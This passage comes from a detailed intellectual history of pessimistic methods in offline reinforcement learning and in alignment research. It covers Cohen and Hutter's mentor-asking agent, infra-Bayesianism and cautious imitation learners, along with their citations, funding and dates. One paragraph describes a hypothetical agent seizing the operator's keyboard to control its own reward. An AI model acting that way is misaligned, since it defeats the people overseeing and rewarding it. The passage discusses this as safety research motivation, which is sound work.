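Yu and colleagues had proved something similar for MOPO in May. Their learned policy does at least as well as any other policy, minus twice the penalties the other policy would incur. But they added up the penalties along the path predicted by the learned model, and they assumed that a valid penalty was available. Jin and colleagues add up the penalties along the path in the real environment and construct a valid penalty for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions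 of known features. If every state and action has its own feature, their penalty is proportional to 1/√(n + 1), almost the same as in the two-action example at the start. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can do better except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

The penalty, they wrote, "simply flips the sign of the bonus function" for exploration, so they could reuse much of the existing theory of exploration.

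### What the authors said they wanted

| Work | First posted | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|
| Laroche and colleagues (SPIBB) | December 2017 | Never do worse than the policy already in use |
| *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (BCQ) | December 2018 | Stop learners from trusting values the data cannot support |
| Kumar and colleagues (BEAR) | June 2019 | Learn reliably from data of varying quality |
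| Kidambi and colleagues (MOReL) | May 2020 | Healthcare, industrial automation, driving, recommendations |
| Yu and colleagues (MOPO) | May 2020 | Driving and healthcare; learning new tasks from old data |
| Kumar and colleagues (CQL) | June 2020 | Use large datasets where live trials are costly or dangerous |
| Buckman and colleagues | September 2020 | Explain and unify existing methods |
| Jin and colleagues | December 2020 | Guarantees for medicine and driving with few assumptions about the data |

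None of the five 2020 papers gives the risks of highly capable AI as its motive. The broader-impact statements of MOReL and MOPO come closest. Kidambi and colleagues want scrutiny of reward functions so that algorithms are "aligned with societal norms", and Yu and colleagues mention the difficulty of writing a reward that is "aligned with human objectives". Neither statement cites anyone on the subject.

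The funding these papers acknowledge is also conventional for machine learning. The NSF and a JP Morgan fellowship supported work on MOReL. Intel, Lam Research and Google were among MOPO's funders, and DARPA's Assured Autonomy program funded CQL. Buckman and colleagues thank a Canadian government-backed AI chair program. As with robust MDPs earlier, these papers treat safety as a practical matter of not crashing cars or harming patients.

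### What they cited, and how quickly

| Paper and version | Pessimism papers of 2020 cited | Robust MDPs | Safe RL | Asking for help | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidambi and colleagues, later version extending the NeurIPS 2020 paper | MOPO, CQL | Only a paper on robust policy improvement | Yes | No | No |
| Yu and colleagues, version with a broader-impact statement | MOReL | No | One thesis | No | No |
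| Kumar and colleagues (CQL), revised version | Neither MOReL nor MOPO | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Buckman and colleagues, preprint | MOReL, MOPO, CQL | Yes | Yes | One paper on learning from a teacher | Cohen and Hutter |

In their related-work section, Jin and colleagues discuss MOReL, MOPO, CQL and a paper by Buckman and colleagues that was then three months old. The section does not discuss robust MDPs, asking for help or alignment, though the paper may cite work on these topics elsewhere.

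Among these five papers, there are ten pairs in which the later paper could have cited the earlier one, and in eight of them it did. This matches the 80% rate assumed in the earlier worked example of how much evidence a missing citation provides. The sample is small, and later revisions may have added some of the citations. These papers also addressed the same problem, often using the same benchmark tasks, so the rate is probably lower for related work in another field.

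Both misses come from CQL, and they are not due to ignorance. Sergey Levine co-wrote both MOPO and CQL, which appeared less than two weeks apart, and the MOPO paper thanks Aviral Kumar, CQL's first author, for technical help. Yet the revised CQL paper does not cite MOPO, even though the two are closely related. Perhaps the CQL researchers saw methods that learn a model of the environment as a separate topic.

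This matters for the missing alignment citations. Levine and Kumar worked at Berkeley, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had written *Inverse Reward Design*, with its worst-case planning over rewards, in 2017. Neither CQL nor MOPO cites it. If Levine could omit his own paper, the absence of *Inverse Reward Design* says little about whether he or his colleagues had read it. (Stuart Russell, one of its authors, joined the work on offline pessimism in 2021 as a co-author of Rashidinejad and colleagues.)

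Buckman and colleagues cite Cohen and Hutter, which is a documented link from offline RL to the alignment literature but weak evidence of borrowing. Cohen and Hutter's paper came out in June 2020, so the link formed quickly, although Buckman and colleagues may have added the citation in a revision after September. They never mention Cohen and Hutter in the main text, where they credit similar algorithms to safe RL and robust MDPs. They also claim no novelty for the idea of pessimism, which they call intuitive and common to many contexts. MOReL and MOPO were already public in May, before Cohen and Hutter's paper, and Kidambi and colleagues attribute "a notion of pessimism" to an offline RL paper that Yao Liu and others posted in 2019.

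All five papers acknowledge the theory of exploration, more consistently than any other source. Kidambi and colleagues took their known and unknown regions from E³ and Rmax. Yu and colleagues adapted their definition of a valid error estimate from a paper on interval estimation, an optimistic exploration method. Kumar and colleagues note that exploration researchers had used bounds on Q-values "in the opposite context". Buckman and colleagues present their principle as the counterpart of optimism, and Jin and colleagues flipped an exploration bonus. Cohen and Hutter's agent came from a similar reversal.

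## June 2020: Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter wanted to design an agent that would avoid disasters nobody had described to it. Their agent assumes the worst about what it doesn't know, as do the offline RL algorithms published that summer, but unlike them it learns while it acts, can ask a mentor for help, and doesn't need the world to be an MDP. They defined what such an agent should compute and proved theorems about it, but did not build one.

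### How the agent decides

The agent begins with a list of world-models, possibly infinite, and a prior credence in each. A world-model takes everything that has happened so far plus a proposed action, and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent scales values to the same range, so a policy that earns 0.6 at every step has a value of 0.6. At each step, the agent does four things:

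1. It updates its credence in each world-model using Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the world-models by credence and takes them from the top until their combined credence exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over this set, that is, max over π of min over ν of V(π, ν), where V(π, ν) is the value of policy π if world-model ν is true.
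4. It decides whether to follow that policy or let the mentor choose the action.

For the fourth step, the agent also keeps a list of mentor-models, which are hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. It draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, according to its credences, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were true. It then draws a random positive number Z. If the mentor's value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than Z, the agent asks the mentor. Z can be arbitrarily small, so the agent has some chance of asking whenever the mentor looks even slightly better. It also has some chance of acting alone however good the mentor looks, because Z can exceed 1, unless its own worst-case value is 0, in which case it always asks.

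In the earlier example with actions A and B, the agent had credences of 76%, 23% and 1% in models where B succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With β at 0.95, it keeps the first two models, values B at 0.5 and prefers A, which is worth 0.6. Suppose it thinks the mentor is equally likely to always take A or always take B, and that Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent has a 38% chance of drawing both the mentor who takes B and the model where B succeeds 90% of the time. It then compares 0.9 with 0.6 and asks the mentor when Z is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time, so it asks on about 6% of steps. If the mentor takes B and it succeeds four more times in a row, the agent's credence in the 0.9 model reaches 97%. The agent then considers only that model and takes B without asking.

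### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world-model and the mentor's true policy are both on the agent's lists. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the chance that the agent asks the mentor on any given step falls to zero.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent always keeps some credence in a mentor-model and a world-model that together predict noticeably more reward than its own policy earns. It would then keep asking the mentor, sometimes many times in a row. From those runs it would learn to predict accurately what happens over the next k steps when the mentor acts, so any remaining predicted gain would have to come later. This holds for every k, so the gain would have to come from ever more distant rewards, which discounting makes nearly worthless. With γ = 0.99, rewards from 349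 steps ahead onwards account for less than 3% of the value.

Neither result bounds how long the agent takes. Cohen and Hutter would have liked finite bounds, but they note that no learner can have a regret bound in fully general environments, because some contain traps. Kosoy had obtained a regret bound in 2019 by considering only short, explicit lists of MDPs.

An agent that only copied its mentor would also match the mentor's performance, so the pessimistic agent is worth having only if it sometimes does better. Cohen and Hutter prove that it does better in one toy case. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 0.5, for an average of 0.75. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. For realistic cases, they argue only informally. An agent with β at 99% should act on any pattern it is at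 least 99% sure is real, and they suspect, "hesitantly", that people very often miss such patterns.

### Avoiding what has never happened

The safety theorem covers any event that has not yet occurred, such as the agent draining a reservoir, even if nobody has told the agent about it. The proof uses a "doom" model, which agrees with the true world-model until the event happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent's list contains every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. The list therefore includes the doom model if a program can also recognize the event within slightly tighter limits. Let w be the agent's prior credence in the true model, and let c be its prior credence in the doom model divided by w.

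Until the event happens, the true model and the doom model make identical predictions. No observation can favour one over the other, so credence in the doom model stays at exactly c times credence in the true model.

The models that the agent leaves out of its worst case have a combined credence below 1 − β. If its credence in the doom model is higher than 1 − β, the agent must include that model. Any policy that would drain the reservoir with its next action then has a worst-case value of 0. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent's own worst-case value is 0 and it hands the decision to the mentor. Either way, the agent does not drain the reservoir on its own initiative.

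An unlucky run of observations could still drive down credence in the true model until the doom model drops out of the set. A standard result in probability, Doob's martingale inequality, limits the risk: the chance that credence in the truth ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. The doom model stays in the set as long as credence in the true model stays above (1 − β)/c, which is a fraction (1 − β)/(cw) of its starting value. Therefore

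probability that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(cw)

Suppose c is 0.01 and w is 0.1.

| β | Lower limit on the probability |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | None (the formula gives −49) |
| 0.999 | None (the formula gives 0) |
| 0.9999 | 90% |
| 0.99999 | 99% |

So an agent with β = 0.95, which sounds very cautious, may have no guarantee. The guarantee is weaker for events that take longer to describe. If prior credence halves with every extra bit in a model's description, an event that needs 20 extra bits has a c of about one in a million, and a 90% guarantee then requires β to be around 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts with a high credence w in the true model. This doesn't change c, but raising w from 0.1 to 0.9 gives β = 0.999 a guarantee of about 89%.

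The theorem also applies to good events, because the proof doesn't depend on the event being a disaster. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid draining the reservoir may therefore also avoid a harmless improvement that nobody has tried. The protection ends once the event has happened, even if the mentor caused it by accident.

Cohen and Hutter were concerned that an agent might seize control of its own reward. In their example, an operator watches the agent and types in its reward. The agent might consider one model in which its reward is whatever someone types at that keyboard, and another in which its reward is how satisfied the operator is. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would expect little reward from seizing it, because the operator would not be satisfied. Cohen and Hutter present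 this argument as informal motivation and warn readers not to rely on it. The offline RL papers of 2020 contain no similar argument.

### What it would take to run it

Cohen and Hutter say that the agent is practical only with a very simple class of models. With an infinite list of models, it cannot compute its credences exactly, so it approximates them until it knows which models belong in the set. Planning is even harder, because the pseudocode in their appendix evaluates every possible history k steps ahead, with k large enough that later rewards hardly matter. If γ is 0.99 and the permitted error is 1%, k is 459. With only two actions and two possible results of each, that makes 4^459 histories, or about 10^276. With γ = 0.5, k falls to 7 and there are 16,384 histories, so a computer could handle a toy problem.

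The pseudocode does not quite match the definition of the agent. The definition takes the minimum over whole world-models, so the same model applies throughout, while the pseudocode takes a new minimum at every step, much as robust MDP algorithms do under rectangularity. For the earlier plan to take C and then D, the definition gives a worst-case total of 1 and the pseudocode gives 0. The safety argument still holds, because lower values cannot make the dangerous action attractive, but the program is more pessimistic than the agent in the theorems. The pseudocode is therefore closer than the definition to the robust MDPs of the early 2000s.

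### Turning an optimist around

Cohen and Hutter's worst-case rule came from Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which "directly inspired" their work. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) describes the agent's simplest version, which has a finite list of environments with no randomness. The agent picks the environment where it could earn the most reward and follows the best policy for it. When an observation contradicts that environment, the agent removes every environment the evidence has ruled out and picks again. This can happen at most once for each environment on the list, which limits the agent's mistakes. With ten environments and γ = 0.9, the value of its policy, which can be at most 10, falls more than 0.1 below the best possible on at most about 460 steps.

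Sunehag and Hutter (2015) point out in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* that an agent could satisfy this kind of guarantee by destroying itself, since no policy would do any better afterwards. Cohen and Hutter also cite another of their own papers from June 2020, in which they show that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment cannot be safe. They therefore had a reason from within their own field to make the agent pessimistic instead of optimistic.

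Hutter had also already published the reversal from optimism to pessimism, in a short remark in the 2015 paper with Sunehag. That paper sets out axioms for accepting and rejecting bets. Suppose a bet pays 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't, and the chance of rain may be 40% or 70%. The expected gain is −0.2 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. A rational optimist accepts the bet because it is favourable under at least one of the probabilities, and would accept the opposite bet for the same reason. Sunehag and Hutter explain that swapping the roles of accepting and rejecting turns the axioms into a system for pessimists. A pessimist accepts a bet only if it is favourable under every probability in the set, and so would refuse both bets.

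They even sketched a cautious agent, which would first rule out any action that leads to disaster in at least one environment on its list and then choose optimistically among the rest. They saw that if one action leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to the minimum, and the agent does not know which is which, it will rule out both. Kosoy's 2019 example has almost the same structure, and Kosoy solves the problem as Cohen and Hutter do, by having the agent ask somebody.

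Sunehag and Hutter compare the axioms behind their optimistic agent to a 1989 theory by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which a decision-maker with several candidate probability distributions maximizes the lowest expected utility. They reversed this pessimism because a learning agent has to take risks to gain experience. Cohen and Hutter made their agent pessimistic and had the mentor supply the experience, but they do not cite Gilboa and Schmeidler.

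The 2015 agent had no mentor, so the idea of a mentor came from elsewhere. Cohen and Hutter cite Clouse, Hans and colleagues, García and Fernández, DAgger, Saunders and colleagues, and Kosoy. Kosoy's agent is the most similar of these, but it uses a random draw to choose its policy and the worst case to decide when to ask, while Cohen and Hutter's agent does the reverse. They knew of Kosoy's method, so they may have adapted it. But they trace the technique of drawing a hypothesis at random to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, and Hutter had co-written a 2016 paper on its use in general environments. The random draw alone is therefore not good evidence that they took it from Kosoy.

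### The 32 references

The preprint of Cohen and Hutter's paper lists 32 works.

| Field | Number | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of general agents | 8 | Sunehag and Hutter (2015); seven others by Hutter, alone or with colleagues |
| Alignment | 7 | *Concrete Problems*; Saunders and colleagues; Kosoy; Bostrom; Omohundro; Carey and colleagues; an earlier paper by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter |
| Worst-case planning | 6 | Heger; Gaskett; Iyengar; Nilim and El Ghaoui; Tamar and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues |
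| Safe exploration and asking a teacher | 5 | Clouse; Hans and colleagues; three by García, Fernández and colleagues, including the 2015 survey |
| Learning from demonstrations | 3 | DAgger; Abbeel and Ng; Ho and Ermon |
| Probability and statistics | 3 | Blackwell and Dubins; Durrett; Thompson |
| Offline RL | 0 | |

A few of these 32 works could go in a different row, but none is an offline RL paper. Hutter wrote or co-wrote nine of them. The 2015 survey covers at least six of the other ten works on worst-case planning and asking a teacher, so Cohen and Hutter could have found much of the older literature there.

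The list also omits quantilizers and *Inverse Reward Design*, which are closely related work from Cohen and Hutter's own field. They might therefore have left out BCQ or SPIBB even if they had known about them, so the absence of offline RL is weaker evidence than it would be in a thorough list.

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge support from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied long-term risks to humanity, and from the Australian Research Council, which had also funded Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 paper. The five people they thank include Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2016 paper with Hutter, and Ryan Carey, whose work on agents' incentives they cite. Like the reference list, these acknowledgements connect the paper to the theory of general agents and to alignment research.

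### The January deadline

Cohen and Hutter's agent is older than its June publication suggests. The paper appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), whose *Call for Papers* set a submission deadline of January 31, 2020.

| Event in 2020 | Date | Days after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| COLT submission deadline | January 31 | 0 |
| Cohen's forum post about the agent | February 3 | 3 |
| COLT tells authors its decisions | May 1 | 91 |
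| First version of MOReL | May 12 | 102 |
| First version of MOPO | May 27 | 117 |
| First version of conservative Q-learning | June 8 | 129 |
| COLT begins | July 9 | 160 |

Authors can revise a paper after submitting it. COLT, for example, told them in its *Submission Instructions* to add acknowledgments only in the final version. But the forum post confirms that Cohen and Hutter's main idea was in place by early February. The post already has the paper's title, and in it Cohen describes a conservative agent whose pessimism depends on a single number and whose performance approaches at least the human level. Cohen also writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before acting and would be less likely to outdo a human, though Cohen had not tried to prove the second point.

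Cohen and Hutter therefore did not take their agent from MOReL, MOPO or conservative Q-learning, unless somebody showed them unpublished work. Their reference list includes a preprint from June 2020, so they must have edited it after MOReL and MOPO were public and could have cited both. But by then they had had at most a few weeks to notice the two papers.

The dates also allow for influence in the opposite direction. The post appeared 99 days before Kidambi and colleagues' MOReL, 114 days before Yu and colleagues' MOPO and 126 days before Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning. Rohin Shah, a co-author of *Active Inverse Reward Design*, responded to the post with a summary intended for the *Alignment Newsletter*, so its ideas could have reached people who never read the forum. However, Kidambi and colleagues credit the notion of pessimism to a 2019 offline RL paper that predates the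 post.

MOReL does share one detail with Cohen and Hutter's proof, because its HALT state, like the doom model, leaves the agent with the worst rewards forever. Both groups had a simpler source for this. Kidambi and colleagues were reversing Rmax, while Sunehag and Hutter had taken their example of endless minimum reward from Hutter's 2005 book. The two devices also have different roles, since HALT is part of the algorithm, whereas Cohen and Hutter did not design the doom model into their agent. It is one of countless models on the list, and they single it out only to prove the theorem.

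### Whether the two reversals share an ancestor

Offline RL researchers and Cohen and Hutter both developed pessimistic methods by reversing optimistic exploration methods. Jin and colleagues, who flipped the sign of the exploration bonus, cite a 2010 paper by Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer as one source of that bonus. The algorithm in that paper, UCRL2, succeeded UCRL, which Auer and Ortner published in 2006. Sunehag and Hutter cite the 2006 paper among the earlier uses of optimism that they generalize. The other offline RL papers have similar links.

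| Optimistic method | Offline RL paper that drew on it | Link to Cohen and Hutter |
|---|---|---|
| E³ | Kidambi and colleagues | Cited in Sunehag and Hutter's 2012 paper |
| Interval estimation | Yu and colleagues | An example of the agent framework in Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 paper |
| UCRL and UCRL2 | Jin and colleagues | UCRL is cited in both of Sunehag and Hutter's papers |

So the two reversals share ancestors, about one step back for offline RL and two for Cohen and Hutter. These optimistic methods were all designed for MDPs. Sunehag and Hutter extended the principle of optimism to environments of any kind, and Cohen and Hutter inherited that generality.

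Each pessimistic method also resembles the optimistic method it came from more than it resembles the other pessimistic method. Jin and colleagues' penalty applies to each state and action separately, as the exploration bonus does. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent discards implausible environments and then takes a maximum over the rest. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does the same with a minimum. If either group had copied the other, the two methods would probably share some detail, such as a count-based penalty in Cohen and Hutter's agent or a credence threshold in Jin and colleagues' algorithm, but neither of these appears.

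Interval estimation, as Sunehag and Hutter describe it, keeps every MDP whose transition probabilities fall within confidence intervals and acts on the most favourable one. Acting on the least favourable one instead gives a robust MDP much like Nilim and El Ghaoui's.

Offline RL theorists have continued to borrow from research on exploration. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents two standard penalties, both modelled on the bonuses in the exploration algorithm UCB-VI. One is the Hoeffding penalty of Rashidinejad and colleagues. The other, named after Bernstein, also accounts for how much outcomes vary, so an action with very consistent results gets a smaller penalty for the same number of trials. In the worst case, a learner using the Bernstein penalty needs as little data as any method could.

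The reversal to pessimism did not come from the earlier work that both groups drew on. A 2015 remark about pessimism shows that the idea was already available to Cohen and Hutter in the work that inspired them. Offline RL researchers had a practical reason to arrive at it themselves, because their learners kept overestimating the value of actions that the data hardly covered. The evidence fits two groups that started from the same theory of exploration and reversed it separately.

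### Infra-Bayesianism

In August 2020, the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote the 2019 paper on delegation, and Diffractor published another worst-case theory, infra-Bayesianism. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they say they had worked on it for five months. Diffractor is the forum name of Alexander Appel, as adamShimi notes in a later guide. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan introduced Kosoy as a research associate at MIRI.

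Cohen and Hutter's proofs assume that the true world-model is on the agent's list. Kosoy and Appel wanted to avoid this assumption because a real agent is part of a world that is more complicated than anything it can compute. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes only some property of the world. For example, a hypothesis about a sequence of bits might be that every other bit is 0, with the rest left unspecified. Each hypothesis is the set of all environments with that property, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst environment in the set. They call the imaginary opponent who picks that environment Murphy.

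Much of the theory concerns how such an agent should learn. In one of Diffractor and Vanessa's examples, the agent doesn't know which of two environments it is in. It sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails".

| | COPY | REVERSE HEADS |
|---|---|---|
| Coin shows tails, agent says "tails" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coin shows tails, agent says "heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin shows heads, agent says "tails" | 0 | 1 |
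| Coin shows heads, agent says "heads" | 1 | 0 |

Before the flip, the best plan is to always say "tails". That earns 0.5 on average in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming whatever the coin shows earns 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the coin then shows heads, an agent that looks only at what can still happen sees a worst case of 0 for both answers and has no reason to stick to its plan. The infra-Bayesian agent also counts the reward it would have received in each environment if the coin had shown tails, so it still says "tails".

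Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps no such record. With only these two models in its set, it would value both answers at 0 after seeing heads, so it would ask its mentor. The two theories share a rule for choosing policies but differ in how they use new evidence, and infra-Bayesianism has no built-in mentor.

Kosoy and Appel say that they build on imprecise probability, a branch of statistics that represents uncertainty with sets of probability distributions. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes their central object as a generalization of those sets. They also name Kosoy's earlier work on forecasting with incomplete models and on rewards that an agent cannot observe. The edited version of their introduction does not mention Cohen and Hutter, robust MDPs or offline RL. They now recommend Brittany Gelb's newer introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which traces the framework to Kosoy's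 alignment research agenda.

Cohen and Hutter's agent and infra-Bayesianism are another case of shared ancestry, in this case from imprecise probability. The idea reached the agent through Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 paper, which refers to imprecise probability and cites the statistician Peter Walley. It reached infra-Bayesianism more directly.

Cohen told Kosoy that they had been thinking along similar lines. Kosoy, who had begun working in this direction in 2016, promised to read Cohen's paper and then concluded that the two theories were very different, because Cohen's is about avoiding traps and Kosoy's is about worlds that no hypothesis fully describes. Cohen replied that the rules for choosing actions were still alike. Cohen and Hutter had cited Kosoy, and Cohen had announced their agent on the forum where Kosoy published. More than six months later, Kosoy apparently still had not read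 about it. Offline RL researchers had less reason to follow that forum and could easily have missed it too.

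## 2021 to 2023: shared authors, shared funders and reference lists

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *Inverse Reward Design* in 2017, also co-wrote the offline RL paper that Rashidinejad and four colleagues posted in March 2021. That paper is a good place to look for signs that pessimism passed from alignment research to offline RL, because at least one of its authors knew some of the alignment work.

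### How well the data must cover the best policy

Rashidinejad and colleagues wanted a learner that does well whether its data come from an expert or from a mixture of good and bad behaviour. They describe the data with a coefficient C\*, the smallest number such that, for every state and action,

(share of the best policy's time spent there) / (share of the dataset recorded there) ≤ C\*

where earlier steps count for more of the policy's time because of discounting. Suppose the best policy spends 30% of its time taking one particular action in one particular state, and 10% of the records show that combination. The ratio is 3, so C\* is at least 3. If the best policy itself collected the data, C\* is 1. If the best policy does something that the data never show, no finite C\* exists. Many earlier guarantees needed a limit like this for every policy, so the data had to cover even actions that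 no sensible policy would take.

For a single decision, C\* is 1 divided by the best action's share of the data. With N records, the pessimistic rule loses at most about √(C\*/N), ignoring constants and logarithms. In the example with 100 trials of A and two of B, C\* is 1.02 if A is the better action, and the bound is 0.10. If B is better, C\* is 51 and the bound is 0.71, which guarantees very little.

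When the best action makes up half the data or less, no method can achieve an expected loss much below √(C\*/N). When it makes up more than half, choosing the most common action works far better. With 200 records, two thirds of them from the best action, this gives an expected loss below 0.00001, while √(C\*/N) is about 0.09. A pessimistic rule with a heavy enough penalty also chooses the most common action, because the penalty outweighs the average rewards. But Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty is best in both situations. They contrast this with the optimistic rule for online bandits, which does achieve the best possible regret, so changing the exploration bonus into a penalty does not preserve all of its guarantees.

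Pessimism does better when there are several states and one decision to make in each. Copying the most common action can now fail however much data there is, because the recorded policy may usually choose well but mostly choose badly in a few states. If C\* is 1.1, there are problems where the imitator's loss never falls below 0.1. With S states, the pessimist's loss is at most about

√(S(C\* − 1)/N) + S/N

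and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. For 10 states and 10,000 records, the formula gives 0.001 if the data come from an expert and about 0.033 if C\* is 2. The learner doesn't have to be told which kind of data it has.

For full MDPs, the results are less complete. Rashidinejad and colleagues could not settle whether their method is the best possible when the data are close to, but not quite, an expert's. The method may also need 1/(1 − γ)² times as much data as the theoretical minimum, which is 10,000 times as much if γ is 0.99. They thought a Bernstein penalty and some other refinements would remove this extra factor.

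### What Russell's name is evidence of

The March 2021 version lists more than 90 references, none of which is an alignment paper. *Inverse Reward Design* is also missing, and its absence can't be due to ignorance. The list includes Buckman and colleagues, who cite Cohen and Hutter, so anyone who followed that reference could have found the 2020 agent. Marcus Hutter appears only as a co-author of a 2012 paper on how much data it takes to learn an MDP.

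The paper acknowledges where its pessimism came from, noting that "a similar algorithm design" had appeared in the work of Jin and colleagues. It thanks Zhaoran Wang, who co-wrote that work, Aviral Kumar, who was first author on the conservative Q-learning paper, and Yao Liu, whose earlier work Kidambi and colleagues had credited with a notion of pessimism. By then, explicitly pessimistic methods had been spreading through offline RL for ten months. The paper's penalty depends on counts, as Jin and colleagues' does in the simplest case, whereas *Inverse Reward Design* takes the worst of several reward functions. So nothing in the method suggests that Russell brought the pessimism from alignment research. His co-authorship is better evidence that people from the two literatures were working together after each had its own version of the idea.

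The funding is even weaker evidence. Paria Rashidinejad had partial support from Open Philanthropy, which had also helped to fund *Inverse Reward Design*, and from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports research in many subjects. The NSF supported two of the other authors. A grant to a researcher can cover several projects, so we can infer little from it about the purpose of one paper. The applications this paper mentions are healthcare, driving and recommendations.

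### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

In February 2021, a month before that paper, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* adapted the 2020 agent's pessimism to a learner that receives no reward. This learner tries to act as a human demonstrator would, in a world that never resets. According to the paper, all earlier theory of imitation learning had assumed that the learner can start again, for example that a driving agent gets a new car after every crash.

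The learner has a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability for every action. It ranks them by credence and keeps a hypothesis if its credence is at least α times the combined credence of itself and everything ranked above it. For example, with credences of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% and α at 0.05, it keeps the first three. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the learner asks the demonstrator for help.

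Suppose two hypotheses remain, one in which the demonstrator turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and another in which the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The learner gives each turn the lower of its two probabilities, 0.4 for left and 0.3 for right, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the hypotheses agreed, it would never ask. The 2020 agent needed a separate rule for deciding when to call its mentor, but here the same calculation makes the learner cautious and determines how often it asks for help. Cohen and colleagues say that the 2020 agent inspired their use of a minimum over the top hypotheses.

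While the true hypothesis stays in the set, the learner is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. The demonstrator may also take that action when asked, so if the learner asks with probability θ, the total probability of the action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. With θ at 0.2, an action the demonstrator would take once in 1,000 times happens at most 1.2 times in 1,000, and an action the demonstrator would never take does not happen. The true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial credence, so setting α to a hundredth of w makes this probability at least 99%.

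Over a long run, the factors of 1 + θ multiply, and the guarantee about disasters becomes weak. If an event is already very rare under the demonstrator, squaring its probability, say from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁰, can tighten the bound only about eightfold.

The learner also asks less and less often. If there are |A| possible actions,

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³

The cube arises because the proof limits the squared disagreement among hypotheses only on steps where the demonstrator acts, and those steps occur with probability θ. The bound allows the learner to keep asking forever as long as its requests become less frequent, for instance with probability 1/√t at step t. Cohen and Hutter had no finite bound of this kind in 2020, though imitation is also easier than RL.

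Cohen and colleagues tested the learner on a made-up travel agency whose three clients want restaurant recommendations. For each request, an employee makes four random yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, with probabilities that suit the client. Clients quit if they become nearly sure that the recommendations don't follow those probabilities. The learner began with about half a million hypotheses and α at 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, it asked the employee an average of about 487 times, or on roughly 4% of requests, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. If the initial credences are equal, the theorem only limits the sum of θ³ in this example to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The learner did far better than this bound, which is too loose to help anyone decide how much of the employee's time to set aside.

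The result also assumes that the true demonstrator is on the list. Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption is often unrealistic and that they have no general advice on estimating w, which the designer needs in order to choose α.

### An alignment paper that cites the roboticists

The 2022 journal version of Cohen and colleagues' paper has 18 references. Five are to robot-learning papers on when a learner should query its demonstrator, including SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and their successor LazyDAgger. Cohen and colleagues single these papers out because they "resemble our work" in querying actively and taking risk into account. None of the five appears in the 32 references of Cohen and Hutter's 2020 paper, so the citations show alignment researchers discovering, or at least first acknowledging, the parallel work in robotics. The list includes a 2022 survey, so they revised it after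 first posting the paper, and a reviewer may have suggested some of the additions.

The list has no paper on pessimism in offline RL. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* and Rashidinejad and colleagues' paper came out a month apart and both combine imitation with pessimism, but neither cites the other in these versions. Both cite a 2010 paper by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell on how an imitator's errors compound.

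The two groups also have a funder in common. Cohen and colleagues had support from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the Leverhulme Trust funds, and from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, among others. Despite this, the two groups apparently did not know of each other's papers, or did not think them relevant. The imitation paper thanks Jan Leike for his encouragement to write about imitation learning. Cohen and Hutter had also thanked Leike in 2020.

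### ThriftyDAgger: asking on a budget

LazyDAgger came from AUTOLAB, a robotics laboratory at Berkeley. It hands control to a person when the robot's action seems likely to differ too much from the person's, and keeps the person in charge until the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. This reduces the number of interruptions. In September 2021, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues at the same laboratory published *ThriftyDAgger*, which introduced a new rule for when the robot should ask for help. They argued that a large difference in actions is harmless while a gripper moves through empty air, but that a small one matters when the gripper is grasping something. A test for unfamiliar states can also miss risky steps, because a robot may have seen a delicate step many times and still fail at it.

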